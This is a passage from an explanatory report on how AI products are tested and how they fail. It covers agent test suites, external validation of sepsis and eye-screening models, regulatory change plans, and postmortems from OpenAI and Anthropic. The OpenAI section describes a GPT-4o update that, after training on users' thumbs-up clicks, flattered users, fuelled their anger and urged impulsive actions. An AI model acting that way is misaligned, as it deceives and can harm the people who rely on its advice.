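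HarnessTester found 122 bugs in recent releases of the same agents. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 of those by the time the researchers submitted the paper. In Browser Use, for example, the code that removes passwords and other secrets from the agent's saved history skipped any secret inside a list within another list, leaving it readable in the file. The test that exposed this bug needed only a fake action containing such a secret, not a live model.

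The clinic's parsing and routing faults belong to this family, and in many agents nobody has written the tests that would find them.

### Tests that language models write

Language models now write many ordinary tests too, and the findings of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on how well these tests cover edge cases. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models write tests for 895 complex Java functions, using four prompting methods. Of the 14,320 resulting tests, 28% were unusable. Some crashed or failed to compile, and about 4% of all the tests contradicted the code under test, which the researchers assumed was correct.

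For each function, the researchers listed the boundary values its inputs called for, such as an empty list, a negative number or null (a missing value), and checked how many the usable tests had tried. Where an input could be true or false, the tests tried both over 93% of the time, but they covered only 38.8% of the empty values, 34.8% of the nulls and 23.8% of the negative numbers. When the researchers deleted error-handling code, the tests detected the change about 10% of the time. Programmers call this pattern happy-path bias, a tendency to test normal inputs and runs in which nothing goes wrong.

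GPT-5.4 covered 33% of the nulls when it was prompted only to write tests, and 69% when it was prompted to plan first and then shown which inserted faults its tests had missed.

Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) reported a more favorable result in *Beyond Test Presence*. They scanned Python test files from real code changes, 179,732 from AI agents and 24,941 from people. A program counted how many of five kinds of edge-case value (a missing value, zero, −1, empty text and an empty collection) appeared in each file. The average was 0.62 for a random subset of the agents' files and 0.32 for the human files. Zero, for instance, appeared in 27.7% of the agents' files and 11.2% of the human ones.

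The disagreement comes largely from what each team measured. Shi and colleagues measured the share of a function's necessary boundary values that the tests tried. Jhanglani and colleagues counted the kinds of value in a test file, regardless of how many the code needed. If a function needs six boundary values and the tests try one, the file scores 1 on the count, well above the human average of 0.32, but covers only 17% of what the function needs. AI-written tests could therefore contain more edge cases than human tests and still miss most of the necessary ones. Shi and colleagues did not measure human tests, so their results cannot show whether AI or human tests cover more of the necessary values.

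Both measures may make the tests look worse than they are. Shi and colleagues expected a null test for every input that could hold null, even if the surrounding program never supplies null, and their analysis could not work out the value of 29.3% of the inputs in the tests.

The comparison with human tests has larger problems. The program that Jhanglani and colleagues used misses any edge case stored in a variable, and the researchers accept that this may penalise more advanced human tests. It recognised assertions in 7% of the human files and 16% of the agents', partly because it could not detect a plain style of assertion common in Python. It also found no tests of negative numbers by people or agents, which is almost certainly due to a bug in the program. Python represents −1 as a minus sign applied to 1, so a search for the single value −1 finds nothing. The evidence that AI-written tests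 leave gaps is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are better than human tests.

Jhanglani and colleagues also found more patterns associated with flaky tests in the agents' files (0.41 per file, against 0.30). They counted suspicious code, such as random numbers and file access, not tests whose results changed when rerun.

Even perfect scores on these measures would leave most of the problem unsolved for a model-dependent feature. Null, zero and empty text are edge cases for code, but the message about the glucose meter contains none of them. No rule about data types would lead a human or AI test writer to think of that message.

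### What teams with live systems say they do

Companies rarely publish their test suites, so researchers have to ask developers how they test. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. They also interviewed 20 teams with deployed systems. The paper's best-known figures come from different subsets of this sample, some of them small.

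| Finding | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| 74% have people check outputs | 31 survey respondents with deployed systems |
| 52% use a grader | The same 31 |
| 42% use rule-based checks | The same 31 |
| 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 60 survey respondents with deployed systems |
| 75% of teams use no benchmark | 15 of the 20 teams interviewed |
| Old models kept running beside new ones | Interviews, with one team cited as the example |

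About 23 of the 31 respondents (74%) use human evaluation. The paper says these teams depend "primarily" on it, but respondents could select several methods, so the figure doesn't show which one they rely on most. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share using human evaluation could be from about 57% to 86%.

Human evaluation in this survey also covers two activities. Before release, experts help write test questions and judge the answers. After release, a person often approves each output before it takes effect. In one team, for example, an agent recommends repairs to a computer system and engineers carry them out. This approval can stop a bad output from doing harm, but it doesn't tell the team in advance how often bad outputs will occur, and it depends on the engineer still paying attention after many recommendations. Among the teams interviewed, all those that used graders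 also had people review some outputs. Two teams sent experts the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

A benchmark here means a set of tasks with expected outputs. The 15 teams without one relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. The other five built their own. Teams gave practical reasons for going without. In regulated fields there was little public data, and collecting and labelling examples took months. One team customised its agent so heavily for each client that no single benchmark would fit. An insurance agent's mistakes might appear only later, as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. Coding agents are easier to check because their output can at least be compiled and run against tests.

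Some teams kept an old model running alongside its replacement because they had fitted their prompts, harness and evaluations to the old model's behaviour, and the upgrade broke workflows. Without a benchmark, a team cannot quickly count negative flips, which are items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Keeping the old model is a reasonable stopgap until the provider withdraws it.

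### From notebooks to products

Many features built on AI models start in a notebook, a document in which a data scientist runs code a few lines at a time and looks at the result after each step. Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *It Comes in Notebooks*, interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe about turning notebook code into a product. In a notebook, the data scientist sees each table and notices if a column is empty. Once the code runs automatically every night, nobody looks at the tables, so the team has to write checks to catch such problems.

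Several interviewees had replaced these glances with automatic checks on the data, such as the range of values or the share that is missing. They also wrote unit tests with invented data, but said it could not reproduce the scale or distribution of real data. Two of them therefore tested models on samples that shifted week by week, to imitate how data changes after release. One of the two also started with popular regions, then extended the test to a whole country and eventually to a continent. Another interviewee divided insurance claims by policy level, amount and disease to find groups that the model handled badly. These pre-release tests for distribution shift and weak slices need no unusual tools. Even so, practitioners consistently said that nothing replaced checking the model in production.

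One interviewee described what can happen without such checks. A development team had deliberately not told the operations team about its decisions, to save time on coordination. A change to a database query then introduced an error that stopped nothing and raised no alarm, but gradually made the model's results worse. The interviewee said the damage could have been disastrous, "close to millions of euros". The company added automatic alerts afterwards. This is one person's recollection of a near miss, but it clearly illustrates a failure that an ordinary test suite would not catch, since every program was still running normally.

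### Test suites and failures in use

None of the repository studies compared how often products fail in use with how much their developers test the model. The projects' own tests missed all 250 old bugs that Xiong and colleagues collected, but only because the researchers excluded any bug that an existing test could expose. A fault that a test catches on a developer's laptop usually leaves no public record, so a repository may show which faults a test suite missed but seldom which ones it caught. A suite with a mutation score of 4% probably misses more faults than one with a score of 71%, but nobody has measured how many of those faults reach users.

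Open-source projects may also differ from commercial ones. Hasan and colleagues found their 439 applications by searching for code that uses a known framework, but 17 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had written their own code instead. In the survey, however, 61% of respondents with deployed systems used a framework. A company may have private test sets, paid reviewers and monitoring that never appear on GitHub, or it may have less testing than the open-source projects do.

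The surveys and interviews cannot settle this, because participants chose to take part. Pan and colleagues recruited through university events, an online course and professional networks, and every survey question was optional. Shome and colleagues recruited through their own networks and social media. People who volunteer to discuss their testing probably think about it more than most, in which case the average team tests less than these figures suggest. The interviews and the survey also took place between December 2024 and November 2025, and the models teams use have changed a great deal since.

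## Tested models measured again in hospitals

Repositories and interviews show how developers test, but not how well the finished products work. Medicine has better evidence on that because hospitals record what later happened to each patient, and researchers can compare a model's outputs with those records. In external validation, researchers score a finished model on patients from a place or period that its developers did not use. A developer's own test set often comes from the same hospitals and years as the training data, so a model can score well on it by relying on local habits, such as which blood tests doctors order first.

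### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and patients do better if treatment starts early. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use patient-record software from Epic Systems, which also supplies a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic built the first version from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when a University of Michigan team published a test of it on about 38,500 hospital stays at the university's medical centre.

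The team first measured discrimination, meaning how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from the rest. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the team measured 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

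Hospitals also have to choose a threshold, the score at which the model raises an alert. The team used 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, as Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, noted. For every 1,000 stays, the results were roughly as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
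| **Total** | **66** | **934** | **1,000** |

The model detected 22 of the 66 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, was 22 out of 181, or 12%. Even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they re-examined a patient every time the score passed the threshold, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis in the next four hours. People who receive that many false alarms tend to start ignoring them, which clinicians call alert fatigue.

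An alert is most useful when doctors haven't already noticed the problem. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time, or about five per 1,000 stays. News reports often gave this as 7%, which is the share of all sepsis cases, including those that doctors treated promptly. Healthcare Innovation also reported that 60% of the sepsis patients the model missed still got timely antibiotics. The other 40%, about 18 per 1,000 stays, did not, so the model flagged roughly one in five of the patients whose treatment was late. It alerted on about 38 patients for each one of these it found.

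Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quoted. The company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, and that hospitals need to tune the model before use. It also argued that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients. An Epic spokesperson cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

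The objection about the threshold is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than two-thirds of the cases, and the AUC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold. The Prisma Health result concerns deaths rather than how well the model discriminates. Even a model that discriminates poorly can help if its alerts prompt somebody to look at a patient again, but an association with fewer deaths does not establish that the model caused the reduction.

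Much of the gap probably comes from the oracle, which here is the definition of sepsis that the model's predictions were checked against. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which different hospitals use differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor was already treating the infection. The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

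Because the patients and the definition both changed, the study can't show how much of the gap each change caused, or identify a single missing test that would have prevented the problem. Counting only the warnings that came before a doctor acted would probably have exposed part of it, and Epic could have tried that on its existing data. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in later outside tests of the first version. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

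### The revised model at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It is a different kind of model, and each hospital can fine-tune it on data from its own past patients before turning it on. Epic's own tests gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it.

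| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that are right | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time the developer's figures held up. Two of the four health systems scored above Epic's range, and Michigan scored just below it. The first version had AUCs of only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The new version kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only warnings that came before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no large differences beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group.

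The hospitals needed different thresholds, however. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, while Emory could alert at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%, and the software would still have appeared to work. Alerts also remained a burden at every hospital, since staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours.

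The last column of the table matters too. The model is unreliable without a blood count in a patient's first hour, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The 60% sensitivity applies only to the remaining 70%, so at that threshold the model gave a usable warning for about 42% of all sepsis cases, which readers could not tell from an AUC of 0.82.

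Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is better at spotting infections that patients bring from home than those they develop in hospital. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. These figures fit the pattern, but the researchers did not score the model separately on the two kinds of infection, and the four systems differ in many other ways that could explain the pattern.

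The study's definition of sepsis may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. The definition requires a doctor to have ordered both antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for infection). An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient could then count as a sepsis case that the model had predicted. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. The study also cannot show how much fine-tuning helped, because no hospital used the model without it.

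By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. This damage is called diabetic retinopathy. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen for it and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away for review, and results could take ten weeks. Google built a model that could in principle give a result within ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

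Before the clinic trial, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) externally validated the model on 25,326 retinal photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The model caught 97% of the cases that needed referral, while human graders caught 74%. Its specificity was 96%, compared with 98% for the graders. These were strong results, but all the photographs were "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge.

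*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) then examined how nurses used the system in 11 Thai clinics, through observation and interviews. The model rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to read. Its developers had designed it to reject low-quality images to protect its accuracy, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reported that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds and that the internet connection sometimes failed. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

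At first, any patient whose image the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some patients could not easily take time off work or travel there. Nurses wasted time retaking photographs, and some thought the rejected images showed healthy eyes. Beede (2020) explained in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the researchers then had specialists review rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral. This solved much of the problem for patients without changing the model.

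The earlier test set contained only gradable images, so however large it was, it could not measure how often the model would reject an image. Running the model on every photograph from a few clinics, including the bad ones, would probably have revealed the high rejection rate. The slow uploads and missed days of work only show up when somebody tries the whole procedure on site.

Later studies found that the model still detected the disease accurately. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system caught 91.4% of cases that threatened sight, while the specialists who checked its images caught 84.8%, and specificity was about 95% for both. The system's 91.4% can't be compared directly with the 97% sensitivity from 2019 because the two studies counted different degrees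 of disease.

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the system after it had screened about 600,000 patients there. The researchers drew a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites and had three ophthalmologists grade each image. For severe disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The system graded four severe cases as moderate, but it still referred all 146 patients with severe disease. By the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%. The researchers kept only images on which all three ophthalmologists reached agreement, which may have removed some of the harder ones.

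The rejection rate had barely improved. The system could not grade 20.9% of the images, while the ophthalmologists could not grade 13.1%, so the ophthalmologists could grade at least 351 of the 947 images it rejected. The system rejected about a third of the images from patients over 60, more than twice the 15% it rejected from younger patients. An accuracy figure calculated on gradable images leaves out the patients who got no answer.

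Other eye-screening products have done much worse in the field. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) reports a test in India of a product built from photographs that clinical experts had taken in hospitals, using table-top cameras and drops to widen the pupil. In the test, field workers went from house to house with handheld cameras and used no drops. The product caught 63% of the eyes that needed referral, and only 30% of the eyes it flagged needed referral.

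### How typical these cases are

Nobody can calculate an average gap for hospital models from these studies. Researchers tend to examine widely used products, often at academic centres with sicker patients than most hospitals have. A failure in a famous product also attracts more attention than an uneventful check. But Google employees took part in the favourable Indian study, and companies have reasons to publish good news about their own products. Similar gaps do appear in other sepsis models. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review comparing several, lists an AUC of 0.97 for TREWS in internal testing and a lower but still good 0.88 in later use at five hospitals.

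### Checks before and after a model goes live

Wong and colleagues report that US hospitals commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them on their own patients, and recommend that every hospital do this testing. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) describe a local test of eye-screening products in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*. They invited five companies to have their products tested on 250 people with diabetes in northern India. One company declined. Another, whose product the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, left after an interim analysis showed low specificity. The specificity of the remaining three products ranged from 14% to 96%. One of them reported disease in 446 of 500 eyes, while the specialist who provided the reference grades found it in 133.

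A test on 250 people cannot detect a decline of a few points, but it was large enough to rule out that product. The researchers chose the one with 96% specificity, although it caught only 68% of diseased eyes. After the company made some changes, the researchers installed it at a rural health centre. The paper gives its sensitivity there as 99.6% and its specificity as 64.7%, but these figures appear to be swapped. The specialists found disease in 189 eyes and the product reported it in only 124, so the product cannot have caught more than 66% of those 189. If its sensitivity was really 64.7%, the 68% measured in the local test was a good prediction.

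The same product caught only 26.5% of cases of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, so a hospital needs to score each condition separately. The researchers could confirm visits by only nine of the 64 people referred to an eye doctor. Many of those who hadn't gone gave the harvest season as their reason.

A silent trial tests a model on live cases rather than old records, without showing staff its outputs. Software engineers call this a shadow run. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes both a test on old records and a silent trial of a Google model that reads mammograms for Britain's National Health Service. On past mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services, the model caught more cancers than the first human reader had, with no loss of specificity. The researchers had set the threshold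 separately for each service, as Wong and colleagues' results suggest they should.

They then ran the model silently on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites in London. The trial revealed a distribution shift between the older training data and current mammograms, and the researchers adjusted the thresholds while it was running. The live trial was still needed after a successful test on more than 100,000 women at several services. Xi and Golden, who work at Google, do not report how much the shift would have reduced accuracy.

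Patients, cameras and procedures keep changing after a release, so Brant and colleagues recommend continued monitoring. In their programme, specialists graded a random sample of about 400 images each quarter. About 3% of images showed severe disease, so one quarter's sample contained around 13 severe cases. That is enough to detect a very large drop in sensitivity but not a moderate one, which might take years of samples to confirm. Rejection rates are much easier to monitor, because every image counts towards them and nobody has to grade any.

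### Change control plans for medical devices

When monitoring reveals a problem, the manufacturer may want to retrain the model. Medical device regulators have traditionally reviewed a fixed product, and a significant change can require a new application. This gives companies a reason not to update an ageing model. To address this, the FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

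The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) gives an example. The maker of Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, updated its model under such a plan. The new version had to meet the original's accuracy targets on patients whose data were not used in training, and do no worse than the old version in any subgroup. These conditions are sensible, but an update can meet them and still produce negative flips (cases that only the old version got right).

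Only 28 (16.7%) of the 168 devices using machine learning that the FDA authorised in 2024 had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. A plan covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw, and *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026) notes that it does not permit new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. It also governs only what the manufacturer does to the model, so it would not by itself have led Michigan to use a threshold of 14 or a Thai clinic to improve its lighting.

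Other regulators are also moving to adopt these plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) describes a proposal that would introduce them into European device law. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reported in August 2026 that an international forum of device regulators had finalised principles for adopting them. The rules for devices built on generative models, such as language models, are less settled. That same month, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to evaluate these devices before release and monitor them afterwards.

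## Incident reports from AI services whose tests passed

Most conversations with chatbots and coding agents are private, so when one of these services gets worse, the best account usually comes from the company that runs it. Many software companies publish a postmortem after a serious failure, explaining what went wrong and what they will change. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published detailed postmortems about three episodes in which users got worse answers for days or weeks. The companies' own checks did not stop any of the changes that caused these episodes.

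### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and many of them had started asking it for deeply personal advice. OpenAI did not report how many people received such replies or came to harm.

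Training for an update like this includes reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' clicks probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them.

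OpenAI tested the combined model before release with offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who try out each new model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but no release test measured sycophancy. The company relied on the good test results and released the model despite the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision.

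The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI's A/B tests judge a new version partly by its thumbs-up clicks, and training had just rewarded the model for earning those clicks. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, the training produces more flattery and the A/B test counts it as an improvement. Adding more users to the test would not have corrected this bias. OpenAI did not give this explanation, but it accepted that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy.

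OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the fixed instructions the model receives with every conversation. This change quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users were due to follow on Tuesday, April 29, five days after the release began.

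OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Most importantly, it committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B test looks good. This matters because testers may notice a problem that nobody has named yet, whereas a sycophancy evaluation covers one that OpenAI already knows about. But the commitment will be hard to keep, because testers will sometimes be uneasy about a good model, and each time somebody will have to hold back a release with excellent scores.

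### Three overlapping faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's models gave worse answers because of faults in the systems that run them, not because the model itself had changed, as it had in the GPT-4o update. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and aims to give users equally good answers on all of them. Before a change reaches everyone, the company normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, has engineers try it by hand, and releases it to small "canary" groups.

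The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in much longer texts, and from August 5, about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the problem much bigger, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that anyone who reached the wrong server was likely to go back to it with their next message, so even when the average was 0.8%, a few users got poor answers repeatedly while many noticed nothing.

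The second fault corrupted the output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers with Google chips, and those servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. A few people who wrote in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of a reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

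The third fault affected how the servers chose the next token from those probabilities. Suppose a model has written "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 98%. If the server loses the most probable token, the model has to choose from the remaining 2% and will write something odd. Anthropic had seen tokens disappear like this in December 2024 and had installed a workaround. Its engineers later traced the problem to rounding. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the most probable token could differ between them.

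In late August, Anthropic released what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a second problem. To save time, the servers found the most probable tokens with an approximate method. Its mistakes were supposed to affect only very improbable tokens, but it sometimes returned completely wrong results. This happened only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. It also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work perfectly once and fail the next time.

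Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded, as the software blogger Willison pointed out in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025). By late August the complaints were frequent enough for Anthropic to investigate. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) described some of them as detailed bug reports, and Anthropic thanked users in its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), for reports that had helped to isolate the faults.

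On September 2, Anthropic reversed the change that had caused the corrupted output. It released a fix for the routing on September 4, but the fix did not reach all customers who used Claude through Amazon until September 18. It also undid the token-selection change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4. After noticing that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same fault, it undid the change for that model on September 12. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers had been unable to reproduce the fault there.

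### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the server faults

One reason Anthropic gave was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, if a stray character breaks a program, the model may use the error message to repair the line. A benchmark that checks only whether the finished program works would count this as a success, even though the user waited longer and saw the error. Anthropic also said that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Even if every misrouted request had failed completely, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would have lowered the score on a test of single questions by less than a percentage point, which is far too little to detect with most test sets.

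The evaluations also did not run continuously on the live service. A benchmark that sends questions straight to a correctly configured server cannot detect a router that sends users to the wrong server. Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

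Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, continuous quality evaluations on the live service, and tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy. It added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and replaced the approximate method for finding probable tokens with an exact but slightly less efficient one.

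These remedies rely heavily on evaluations, which the programmer Mike Hearn thought missed the point. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quoted a comment in which he was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests". The code that Anthropic published to demonstrate the token-selection fault printed its results without comparing them with the correct ones.

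Hearn had seen only a few snippets of code, so he could not know what other tests Anthropic had, but he was right that this calculation has a correct answer. A test can find the most probable tokens with the exact method and check that the approximate method gives the same ones, so nobody has to judge a paragraph of text. The test would have to run on Google's chips, because the published example worked correctly on an ordinary processor. It would also have to run with many different numbers of requests. Even then, it might have missed a fault that came and went depending on the surrounding operations. The routing fault looks easier to catch, because a program could count the short requests that reach servers meant for long ones.

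### The caching fault in Claude Code

Seven months later, in April 2026, another Anthropic postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code. This time the problems were in the harness and its settings, while the models and servers were working normally. One problem was a coding mistake that made Claude lose track of its own reasoning.

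When Claude works on a programming task, it reasons in text before it acts. The harness normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation and sends it back with each later request, so that Claude can see why it made earlier edits. Reprocessing a long conversation for every request would be slow and expensive, so Anthropic's servers keep the part they have already processed in a temporary cache. If the user is away long enough, the servers delete the cached part to make room and have to process the whole conversation again when the user returns.

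Anthropic wanted to make that return faster and cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness would clear the old reasoning once, which left less text to process. After that it would keep reasoning as usual. The intended logic was roughly as follows (a simplified illustration, not Anthropic's code):

```
before each request:
    if minutes_idle > 60:
        clear_old_reasoning = true

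    send(conversation, clear_old_reasoning)

    clear_old_reasoning = false   # missing, in effect, from the release
```

In the version Anthropic released on March 26, the instruction to clear reasoning stayed on once a session had been idle for an hour. Every later request in that session made the servers discard all but the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning for its current step.

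Suppose Claude decides before lunch to leave a file alone because the payroll system depends on it. After lunch it can still see the messages and edits, but soon it can no longer see its reasons for avoiding that file, so it may well change the file. Users complained that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Some also said they were reaching their usage limits unusually fast. Anthropic believes the same fault caused this, because removing reasoning from each request meant the cached text no longer matched, so the servers had to process it again.

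The change passed reviews by several people and by automated tools, as well as unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. A reasonable test that resumes an idle session and sends one message would miss the fault, because the harness is supposed to clear the reasoning at that point. To find it, a test has to send a second message and check that the instruction to clear is now off. This check doesn't require judging the quality of an answer, and it would work with a mocked model.

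Anthropic also had trouble reproducing the fault after users complained. An internal experiment interfered, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even in the public version. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10.

Some people routinely leave sessions idle for over an hour, which Anthropic called a "corner case". Willison (2026) often left sessions for an hour, a day or longer, and had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem. Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions left idle for that long, but it could probably have found this in its usage data before deciding how thoroughly to test them.

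An automated reviewer could have helped. Anthropic later ran its code-review tool on the faulty code change, and the tool found the mistake when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This test covered only one known fault, and Anthropic did not say how many false alarms the tool raises on code that works.

### The brevity instruction and the effort setting

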